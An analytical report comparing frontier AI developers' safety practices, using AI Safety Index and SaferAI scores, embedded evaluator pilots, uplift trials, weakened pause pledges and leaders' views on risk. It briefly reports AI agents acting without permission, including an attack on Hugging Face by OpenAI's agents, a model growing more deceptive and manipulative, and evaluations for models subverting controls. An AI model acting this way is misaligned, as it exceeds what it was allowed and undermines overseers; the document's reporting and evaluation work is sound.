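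Weak disclosure can't fully explain the low grades of DeepSeek and Mistral, because both did much worse than the other companies on the standard tests in the Index. But those tests mostly measure refusals, honesty and similar behaviour, so they can't show whether either company privately looks for catastrophic risks.

Alibaba Cloud has the strongest case for a higher grade. Reviewers praised its test results and its openness about how its models misbehave, and they thought it had properly handled an incident in which an agent acted without permission. They also noted retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault, which counts against its practice rather than its disclosure. Its lack of a safety framework is also a real gap, because good behaviour in today's models does not show what the company would do if a future model turned out to be dangerous.

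## Finding the measures that are most often missing

Some safety measures are missing at nearly every AI developer, including those with the best grades, while others are missing mainly at the lowest-ranked companies. A measure that all nine companies in the AI Safety Index lack can't explain why Mistral scores below Anthropic, even if its absence is dangerous. A missing measure suggests that a company is unwilling or unable to adopt it only if rivals already have, since otherwise it may be that no one knows how.

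### Tests and reviews that nearly every company skips

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review, although the leading companies had experience with such trials. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6. One tested whether the model could act as a creative expert in biology. In the other, people with PhD-level expertise tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied on expert testers, long automated tasks and knowledge tests. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5's model card. Panoplia Laboratories included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a randomised trial that compared novices doing laboratory work with AI help to novices who had only the internet.

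So the companies know how to do these trials but haven't done them often enough to keep up with their own releases. A new trial on biological weapons might not have changed much for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, because all three already treat their models as possibly dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below its threshold for biological and chemical risk. A trial on that model would have been more useful because it could have shown that this conclusion was wrong.

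Google ran one controlled experiment with people to measure how well its model could change their beliefs. The model was more persuasive than a non-AI baseline but stayed below Google's alert level. This doesn't contradict the institute's finding, because the experiment wasn't an uplift trial, which measures what a model helps people do.

Independent review of evaluations is also rare. A reviewer checks whether the company ran its tests properly and drew the right conclusions, whereas an outside tester runs separate tests. The institute's grading sheets list all nine companies as "Not Mentioned" under independent review. That seems slightly harsh on Anthropic, since METR reviewed several of its risk reports in the year to October 2026.

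Outside testing is more common, but the companies keep a lot of control over it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave outside testers at most three weeks of continuous access before release, and each has the final say over what goes into its model card. OpenAI told the institute that METR and the British and American government testers have no financial ties to it. It did not say this about Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, though it says payment never depends on the results.

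Tests before public release can still come too late, because a company's own staff use a new model first. That happened at OpenAI. The institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose the timing, but in the institute's grading sheet, Meta reports that outside tests were complete before broad internal use. If Meta's answer is accurate, companies can finish the tests first. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the order.

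From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor will check whether the developer has met its legal obligations on its safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

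The institute's findings on independent review went out of date within months. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier developers committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Evaluators who work inside a company this way are called embedded assessors.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, had argued for embedded assessment in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Its main example was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The problem arose long before a finished model was ready for outside testers, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo also pointed out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo stands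 to gain work from embedded assessment, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument well.

Anthropic had given a team from METR this kind of access by mid-October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

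METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in a few preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Without that right, readers could not tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Two of the projects address gaps that the institute had identified in July:

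- Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. They will look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls during training, testing and internal use.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This comes close to the independent review that was missing at every company.

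Critics were disappointed with the pilot's terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge. He thought it plausible that the pilot satisfied a separate commitment, the White House accord under which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

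Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so outsiders should be able to judge how much its findings cover. Apollo had warned in September that embedded evaluations may not be very useful if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. That last problem will be the hardest for outsiders to check.

In July, none of the rated companies had independent review, so it did little to separate them. If raters now give Anthropic and OpenAI credit for these arrangements, the gap between them and the other companies could grow even if the others' practices don't get worse.

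### What the lower-ranked companies leave out

Readers can use the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets to compare the companies measure by measure. The table covers the evidence for the July index. The five danger areas are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation.

| Developer | Published safety framework | Published whistleblowing policy | Published behaviour specification | Danger areas tested | Outside testing before release |
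|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | No | 5 | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | 4 | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | 4 | Not specified |
| Z.ai | No | No | No | No details | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | None reported | None reported |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | None reported | None reported |
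| Mistral | No | No | No | None reported | None reported |

The lack of a framework separates four of the lower-ranked companies from the other five, but it doesn't single out xAI, which has one.

The lack of a published whistleblowing policy or behaviour specification does not reliably identify a laggard, since Google DeepMind has published neither and is well ahead of the laggards overall. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a behaviour specification, which describes how a company wants its models to act. They are also the only two that publish a whistleblowing policy, although Meta and Google DeepMind have disclosed some details or published related material. xAI has published some of its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI have not.

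Testing for dangerous capabilities matches the overall ranking better, but only if we look at how thorough the tests were. xAI tested as many areas as OpenAI and Meta, but for cyberattacks it reported only two benchmarks, while OpenAI also used simulated networks, a search for flaws in widely used software, and tests by three outside groups. xAI removed the safeguards from Grok 4.1 for some tests, which is good practice, but it did not describe giving the model tools or extra attempts, so its results may understate what the model can do.

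xAI also did not place Grok 4.1 in any risk tier. The company reported that the model had become more deceptive and more manipulative, but it assigned no formal threshold to these results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all stated how their biological and chemical test results compared with the thresholds in their frameworks.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find weaknesses in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to help assess cyber risk, but Z.ai presented its score only as a measure of ability. Z.ai had no safety framework, so it had no published threshold to compare the score with.

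Companies also differ in how they reward outsiders who find flaws. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that reliably defeats its safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on all five of its biological test questions. xAI pays up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws but explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety. It already has a way to receive and reward reports, so it only has to decide to include safety. The four companies below xAI in the table have no public reward programme.

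### Which gaps come from missing knowledge

SaferAI's peer ceilings help separate measures that companies have not adopted from problems that nobody has solved. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may have an adoption problem, since its ceiling is 75% but its median is 20%. They suggest that risk analysis, with a ceiling of 28% and a median of 17%, may have an innovation problem.

The published ceiling for risk analysis must be too low, though, because it equals OpenAI's score and other companies beat OpenAI on some criteria. On written standards for how secure a model must be, G42 scored 90% and OpenAI 10%. Using Meta's score for risk tolerance instead of OpenAI's would by itself raise the ceiling by about two points. The true gap is therefore wider than 11 points, and some of the weakness in risk analysis also comes from companies not adopting what others have written.

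Sorting individual measures is therefore better than sorting whole dimensions. The scores below come from Stelling and colleagues, and the last column is a rough judgement.

| Measure in the framework | Best score | Scores elsewhere | Do companies know how to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule for testing models | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 of 12 at 10% or less | Yes |
| Methods for bringing out a model's full abilities | 90% (OpenAI) | 5 of 12 at 0% | Yes |
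| Protection for staff who report problems | 90% (Anthropic) | 8 of 12 at 10% or less | Yes |
| Security against theft of the model | 74% (Amazon) | xAI and Naver at 0% | Largely |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All 12 at 0% | Yes |
| Process for finding unknown kinds of risk | 10% | 8 of 12 at 0% | Partly |
| Numerical standards for safeguards against misuse | 10% or less | All 12 at 10% or less | Partly |
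| Risk tolerance as probability times severity | 10% (Meta, OpenAI and Magic) | None higher | Only roughly |
| Safeguards against loss of control | 30% (OpenAI) | Median 6% | Mostly not |

A weakness of the peer ceiling is that a low one can mean either that nobody knows how to do something or that no company has wanted to. No company promised not to interfere with outside findings, so the ceiling for that measure is zero, even though a company needs no new science to let evaluators publish what they find. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to such a promise, and the company agreed to them within about a month of its public commitment.

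OpenAI has also dropped a process for finding unknown risks. An early version of its framework set up a dedicated team effort to identify new categories of risk, and warned that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Published research describes methods for open-ended testing. These methods can't guarantee that a company will find every new danger, but that doesn't justify having no process.

Setting numerical standards for safeguards is partly a scientific problem. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time. Outside groups already measure such success rates, and the Chinese national standard sets a minimum refusal rate for forbidden questions, so a company could set a number today. But it probably couldn't show that a 1% limit keeps the danger acceptably low while a 2% limit does not, because that depends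 on how many people attack the model and what they could do with the answers.

This difficulty is greater when a company sets a risk tolerance. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Defining severity is mainly a matter of choosing a limit. Companies have a better excuse for leaving out the probability, because it would be partly a guess.

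Safeguards against loss of control are the clearest unsolved problem. OpenAI lists conditions that would make a misaligned model safe enough, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but gives no measurable test for them. Anthropic promises to make a positive case that its models are safe without explaining how, and Google DeepMind says it is researching the question. A low score here is therefore weak evidence against any single company. A company could still publish a research plan and a date for deciding whether the plan has worked.

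### Whether a written measure is a real one

The peer ceiling reflects only what companies have been willing to write, which weakens the argument that if one company has adopted a measure, others could too. A company can quickly copy a rival's sentence and never act on it. It can also withdraw a promise later, as several leading developers did with their pledges to pause.

Whistleblowing shows how loosely writing and practice can be connected:

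- xAI scored 75% with SaferAI because its framework promises to protect staff who report breaches, but the company has no published whistleblowing policy.
- OpenAI scored only 25% on the same criterion, although it is one of the two companies that do publish a policy.
- The Future of Life Institute considered the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for actively enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of it.

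Even the highest-rated company, Anthropic, does not always follow the process it describes. Its general process for assessing biological risk includes uplift trials, but it did not run one for Opus 4.7. It may have had good reasons, since it applied strong safeguards anyway, but someone who read only the general description would have expected a trial.

A better test of feasibility is whether another company has visibly carried out the measure. Several companies have published detailed capability tests, brought in outside testers and released behaviour specifications, so these measures are clearly feasible. The evidence is weaker for G42's annual external audits and NVIDIA's regular safety drills, because Stelling and colleagues credited the companies for promising them. A developer that lacks such audits or drills may be behind these two companies only in what it has promised.

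The lack of published frameworks and capability tests at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral still counts against them under this stricter test. Five competitors have published both. Some of the four may have tested privately, as the newspaper report about DeepSeek suggests, but they could have published at least a summary. It's unclear from the omission alone whether a company was unwilling or unable to do the work, and a measure's cost affects which is more likely.

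xAI is a different case because it has analysed some of the dangers well. Its framework breaks down the making of a biological or chemical weapon with AI help into five concrete steps, which Stelling and colleagues call the leading practice in the industry. Only Meta scored higher on this kind of risk modelling. But on security against theft, xAI scored 0%, because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon filled nearly three pages on the same subject and named the encryption standards it uses. xAI can't blame the state of the science for that gap.

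## Testing whether cost explains the gaps

A safety measure can require money and staff, delay a release, or let competitors get ahead. An uplift trial takes money and time, while a pause mainly lets competitors get ahead. Publishing a whistleblowing policy takes very little money or staff time and has very little effect on release dates or competition.

### Money and company size

If a shortage of money were the main cause of the gaps, richer companies should score better. Five of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, each reported more than $100 billion in revenue for 2024 or the closest financial year. The other seven took in far less.

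| Group | SaferAI scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $100 billion | Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, NVIDIA 16% | 18.6% |
| Smaller companies | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, xAI 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% | 19.4% |

The averages are almost the same, but the smaller companies' scores vary much more. Those companies have the two best frameworks and the three worst. A lack of money may well have been a problem for Cohere and Magic, which are start-ups. It is a weaker excuse for Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine and had several times Anthropic's revenue in 2024.

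Anthropic is the clearest counterexample to the cost explanation. It published the first framework of this type in September 2023 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), when it was a two-year-old start-up. It came first in the original AI Safety Index in December 2024, when its revenue was less than 1% of Alphabet's.

The Index shows a similar pattern. In July 2026 Google DeepMind scored 2.01, Meta 1.32 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, so the scores of three of the world's richest technology groups span more than a point, and none of them leads. Alibaba had revenue of more than $130 billion in the year to March 2025 but has not published a safety framework. xAI, the clearest laggard, raised about $12 billion in 2024 alone.

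Twelve companies are too few to rule out a moderate effect of money. If we treat them as a random sample, SaferAI's scores are compatible with anything from a nine-point advantage for the giants to an eleven-point disadvantage. But the scores make it unlikely that money explains most of the 26-point gap between Anthropic and Cohere.

Revenue is also a rough guide to what a safety team can spend. Developers rarely publish their safety budgets or staff numbers. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety centre has at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). A rich company's safety team can also be short of staff, but that is because of how the company chose to spend its money.

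### What the missing measures cost

Developers don't publish price lists for safety measures, so the table below is a rough ordering with the few real figures available.

| Measure | Likely cost | Developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a whistleblowing policy that already exists | Almost nothing | Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Naming who can stop a release | A management decision | xAI, Google DeepMind |
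| Writing a safety framework | Some weeks' work for a few people | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Paying outsiders who defeat the safeguards | Top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000 | xAI and the four above |
| Defending against known jailbreaks | Sustained engineering work | xAI and Google DeepMind, when tested in July 2026 |
| Running an uplift trial | Participants, supervisors and months of work | All nine, for the flagship models in the July index |
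| Protecting model weights against the most capable states | More than one company can manage alone | Probably everyone |

The gap in the first row is the hardest to explain by a lack of money. Google DeepMind shared its internal whistleblowing policy with the Future of Life Institute through the survey, and Meta's framework mentions a comprehensive policy, so both companies have already paid to write these documents. Running a whistleblowing system is the expensive part, and California's SB 53 already requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

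The practice in the second row, naming who makes deployment decisions, is almost as cheap as the first. According to the institute's grading sheets, xAI does not specify in its framework who makes these decisions, and Google DeepMind refers only to the "appropriate governance function" in its own. Meta names its Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk. Naming someone might reduce a company's flexibility, but it needs no extra budget.

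Safeguards against misuse cost more, though not so much that only the richest companies can afford them. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment. Other developers should need to spend less because they can copy defences that already work. The cheapest attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area cost an estimated $58 to find with FAR.AI's tools. xAI could have found it for about the same price, plus the staff time to build similar tools.

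Anthropic (2026) reports that it put its stronger ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". These include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security for model weights. Anthropic has an interest in saying its policy was workable, but it did activate the safeguards in May 2025, when it was still much smaller than Google or Meta.

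Costs rise steeply when the attacker is a government. RAND, a research organisation, grades protection for model weights in levels. The highest level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that this level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The level below would protect against theft by states, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has stopped promising to reach it on its own.

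Resources do seem to matter for security. Amazon scored highest on it in SaferAI's study, and Google DeepMind scored highest in AI Lab Watch, though with only 5%. Both belong to groups with huge data-centre businesses, which already have much of the necessary infrastructure. Cost could therefore plausibly explain the gaps at the bottom of the table, but nearly every developer has those. The lower-ranked developers also lack measures from the top of the table, which a shortage of money poorly explains.

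### The cost of putting things in writing

One reply is that publishing a document costs little compared with standing by it. A published policy exposes a company to California's fines and gives employees, customers and investors something to cite in a lawsuit, so the company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to publish as little as possible.

Legal exposure probably explains some vague wording, but it is less convincing as a reason to publish nothing. Z.ai and Mistral missed their Seoul deadline in February 2025, almost a year before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same law and publish both a framework and a whistleblowing policy. The law's maximum fine of $1 million is also small for the largest developers, since Alphabet took in that much in revenue about every 90 seconds in 2024.

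Companies also limit the exposure by writing two documents. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers its legal obligations, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has made a similar split. Its compliance document uses the law's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its voluntary policy focuses on far worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. Courts have not yet settled how well this separation protects a company.

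Legal risk also depends on how a company behaves, since a developer has little to fear from publishing a policy it expects to follow. If fear of lawsuits stops a developer from publishing, that may itself be a sign of weak practice.

### The cost of delay

Some measures are affordable but slow. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are making it harder for researchers to evaluate frontier models. Some testers also told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before release.

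When testing for biological risk, time can matter more than money. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, though they don't show that it is high either. It therefore supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release could fall a generation behind. That delay is probably the best explanation for why no company ran an uplift trial on its flagship model.

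Developers have also changed their testing schedules to save time. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six in 2024, after finding that the shorter interval forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations.

In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and whenever the computing power behind them grew sixfold. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first outside release. Later versions need another only if they have become capable enough to undermine the earlier safety judgement. This sensibly avoids repeating tests on nearly identical models, but it relies on the company noticing when a version is different enough.

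Leading developers sometimes accept a delay. FAR.AI mentions that an unnamed leading lab recently postponed a launch until stronger biological and cyber safeguards were ready.

The risk of delaying a release explains little about why lagging developers are missing documents. A few people can write a framework or a whistleblowing policy while a model is still training, so neither has to hold up the release. xAI published Grok 4's model card six weeks after the model. The rush to release might explain why the card was not ready on the first day, but publishing it a week after the release would not have delayed anything.

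### How four developers weakened their pledges to pause

A pause is probably the most expensive safety measure, because a company that stops while its rivals continue could lose its position for good. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they would hold back a model in some circumstances if it became too dangerous, but all four have since weakened those pledges.

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards could not keep up. Version 3.0, from February 2026, sets out what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

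- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worries Anthropic most. If Anthropic goes ahead in such a race largely because its rivals are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments tied to competitors.

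Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund describe an escape clause in a footnote, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, but now it starts from a lower level and promises more only if others do the same or it has a clear lead.

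OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

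Google DeepMind (2024) said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols. The second option already let it avoid pausing. Its 2026 framework lets it consider competitors when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. The company reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

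In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level until it could reduce the danger. Under its 2026 framework, according to the institute's summary, a senior executive will decide whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The summary does not list stopping development as an option. The institute reports that Meta has backslid on its pause commitments but does not quote the change.

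### What the reviewers and companies say

The institute's reviewers called these changes a "moving goalpost". One judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers objected most to the principle that a company doesn't have to apply its rules strictly when competitors don't apply similar ones.

Anthropic says that the level of risk depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. One of its executives told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Google DeepMind similarly argues that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant company adopts them.

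This argument has some merit, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever capable model is easiest to break, so strict safeguards at one company may just send that person to another. But the argument is weaker for dangers that come from a company's own model, such as sabotage by an AI system inside the company, because a rival's carelessness does not make that model any safer.

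Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's change, because they thought it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They came to a more positive view, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They preferred an honest, weaker policy to a strict one that the company would not follow.

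Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, which means it gave up the pledge before competition forced it to choose.

The retreat was also partial. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The company also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the Google update that considers rivals' safeguards also raised the company's security standard for misuse risks.

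### Why competition explains the leaders better than the laggards

These cases are good evidence that cost can weaken safety commitments even when a developer accepts the risks. In its policy, Anthropic discusses threats to human existence in detail but says it can't follow its own recommendations alone. Disbelief in the risks explains this poorly, while fear of losing ground to competitors fits both the timing and the wording.

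Competition explains much less about why xAI or Mistral trails Anthropic. xAI was already far behind in 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. A retreat by the leaders narrows the gap, so it cannot have created the gap. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework, so they had no pause pledge in one to weaken.

SaferAI's criterion on pausing is worth at most 3.25 points of a company's overall score, so it can explain only a small part of Anthropic's 18-point lead over xAI. Most of the other points are for measures such as clear responsibility, outside checks and specific safeguards. A company can improve its written commitments on these without stopping work on its next model.

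Developers that trail in capability might feel more pressure than the leaders, because every month spent on safety makes it harder to catch up. This could partly explain the gaps at Mistral and DeepSeek. But Meta has also been trying to catch up, and its Index score has risen in every edition, so this pressure evidently doesn't prevent a company from improving.

Lagging developers may also influence the leaders. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google's framework factors in how well other public models are protected. Grok 4.5 has weak safeguards and might trigger such clauses, although it is unclear whether OpenAI would class it as high-risk. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that FAR.AI tested still had strong safeguards, so competition seems to have weakened these two companies' promises more than their current protection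 against misuse. But as long as the leaders tie their standards to those of their competitors, a developer with weak safeguards gives them a reason to lower their own.

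## Testing whether disbelief or ideology explains the gaps

Disbelief in the risks is a view about facts, so a good experiment could change the mind of a chief executive who thinks AI can't help anyone build a biological weapon. Ideology is a view about what is right. A chief executive who thinks everybody should be able to download AI models might keep that view whatever the experiment found.

### What the leaders say

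The Future of Life Institute collects what each company's leaders have said in public about catastrophic risk. The table lists a sample of these statements alongside two of the July 2026 grades.

| Developer | What its leaders have said | Existential safety | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25% | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman warned of "lights out for all of us" in 2023, but by 2025 expected a "manageable" transition | D+ | C+ |
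| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis compares AI to nuclear energy; Google's Sundar Pichai said the biggest risk could be missing out | D | C+ |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg called deception by AI a longer-term, theoretical risk; Alexandr Wang warns of bioweapons | F | D+ |
| xAI | Elon Musk sees a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" | F | D- |
| Z.ai | Peng Zhang signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe | F | F |
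| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Leaders rarely discuss the subject | F | F |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch says warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics" | F | F |

If disbelief were the main cause of lagging, the companies with worried leaders should do better. Three of them do, but xAI and Z.ai do not, although their chief executives have also publicly endorsed the case for concern. The grades of companies with worried leaders therefore span almost the whole range. Mensch is the only current chief executive in the table who openly dismisses the risks, and his company came last, but the whole sample is very small.

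OpenAI's scores also don't fit the theory. Altman's warnings softened between 2023 and 2025, yet the company's overall score rose from 1.32 in December 2024 to 2.31 a year later.

Disbelief can't explain why even the best grade for existential safety is a D+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no explicit strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, and rated them above other developers only for their research and their support for outside researchers. Amodei's 25% estimate is very high for someone whose company lacks such a strategy.

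### Mistral, where the leader is a sceptic

Mensch's scepticism goes back at least to April 2024. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) quotes him as saying "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work). In another interview that year, he said the debate about existential risk was ill defined and had little scientific evidence behind it. He made the same criticism of the claim that language models could help produce bioweapons.

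He has since criticized his rivals' motives. In June 2026 he accused American companies of a "marketing of fear" meant to cement monopolies, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In September he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026).

This is a minority view among the heads of leading developers, but serious scientists hold something like it. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at a French public research institute, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He thinks such talk does real harm when it dominates the debate. He doesn't run an AI company, so there is less reason to suspect a commercial motive.

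Mensch's disbelief could explain some of Mistral's gaps, including its lack of a published framework, tests for catastrophic abilities and an existential safety strategy. But a company that dismissed only catastrophic risks should still do well on ordinary product safety. The institute's grading sheets include results from several standard sets of tests, three of which appear below. HELM Safety covers matters such as discrimination, harassment and resistance to jailbreaks. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that laws or company policies forbid. The Center for AI Safety's set covers misuse, honesty and harmful behaviour.

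| Developer | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

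Mistral came last on all three. Within HELM Safety, it scored 0.47 for resisting jailbreaks, while every other developer scored at least 0.68. It also scored 0.14 on a test of social discrimination. A developer that doesn't believe in superintelligence still has reason to want a business chatbot that handles questions about race or age properly. Mistral did score 0.90 or more on the other three HELM tests, and the model tested was released in December 2025, earlier than most of its rivals' models. Even so, disbelief in catastrophe doesn't explain a good part of its low grade.

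Mensch told CNBC that the American labs' lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation would close much of it. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that in October he played down apocalyptic risks while promising to catch up within months. So he is not making another argument that a sceptic could make, that Mistral's models are too weak to be dangerous.

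That month, Mistral previewed Large 4, its biggest model so far, with a trillion parameters. The company advertised it as the best open model for several kinds of business work, including cybersecurity. By 29 October customers could download it, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). A model that is good at defending networks may well be good at attacking them, and a developer can worry about that without accepting any theory about superintelligence.

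### What Cohere left out

Cohere's disbelief is narrower. It leaves nuclear risks and self-replicating models out of its framework on the grounds that the research is immature. But immature research is a poor basis for confidence that a danger is either small or large.

The exclusions also explain little of Cohere's low score from Stelling and colleagues. Leaving out a risk should lower the score most in risk identification, where Cohere has 7% and the median is 16%, but that dimension accounts for only about a fifth of Cohere's gap from the median. Governance, where Cohere has 7% and the median is 20%, accounts for almost a third. The exclusions don't justify a low governance score, because a company that addresses only malware and child exploitation still needs someone in charge of those risks and someone to check the work.

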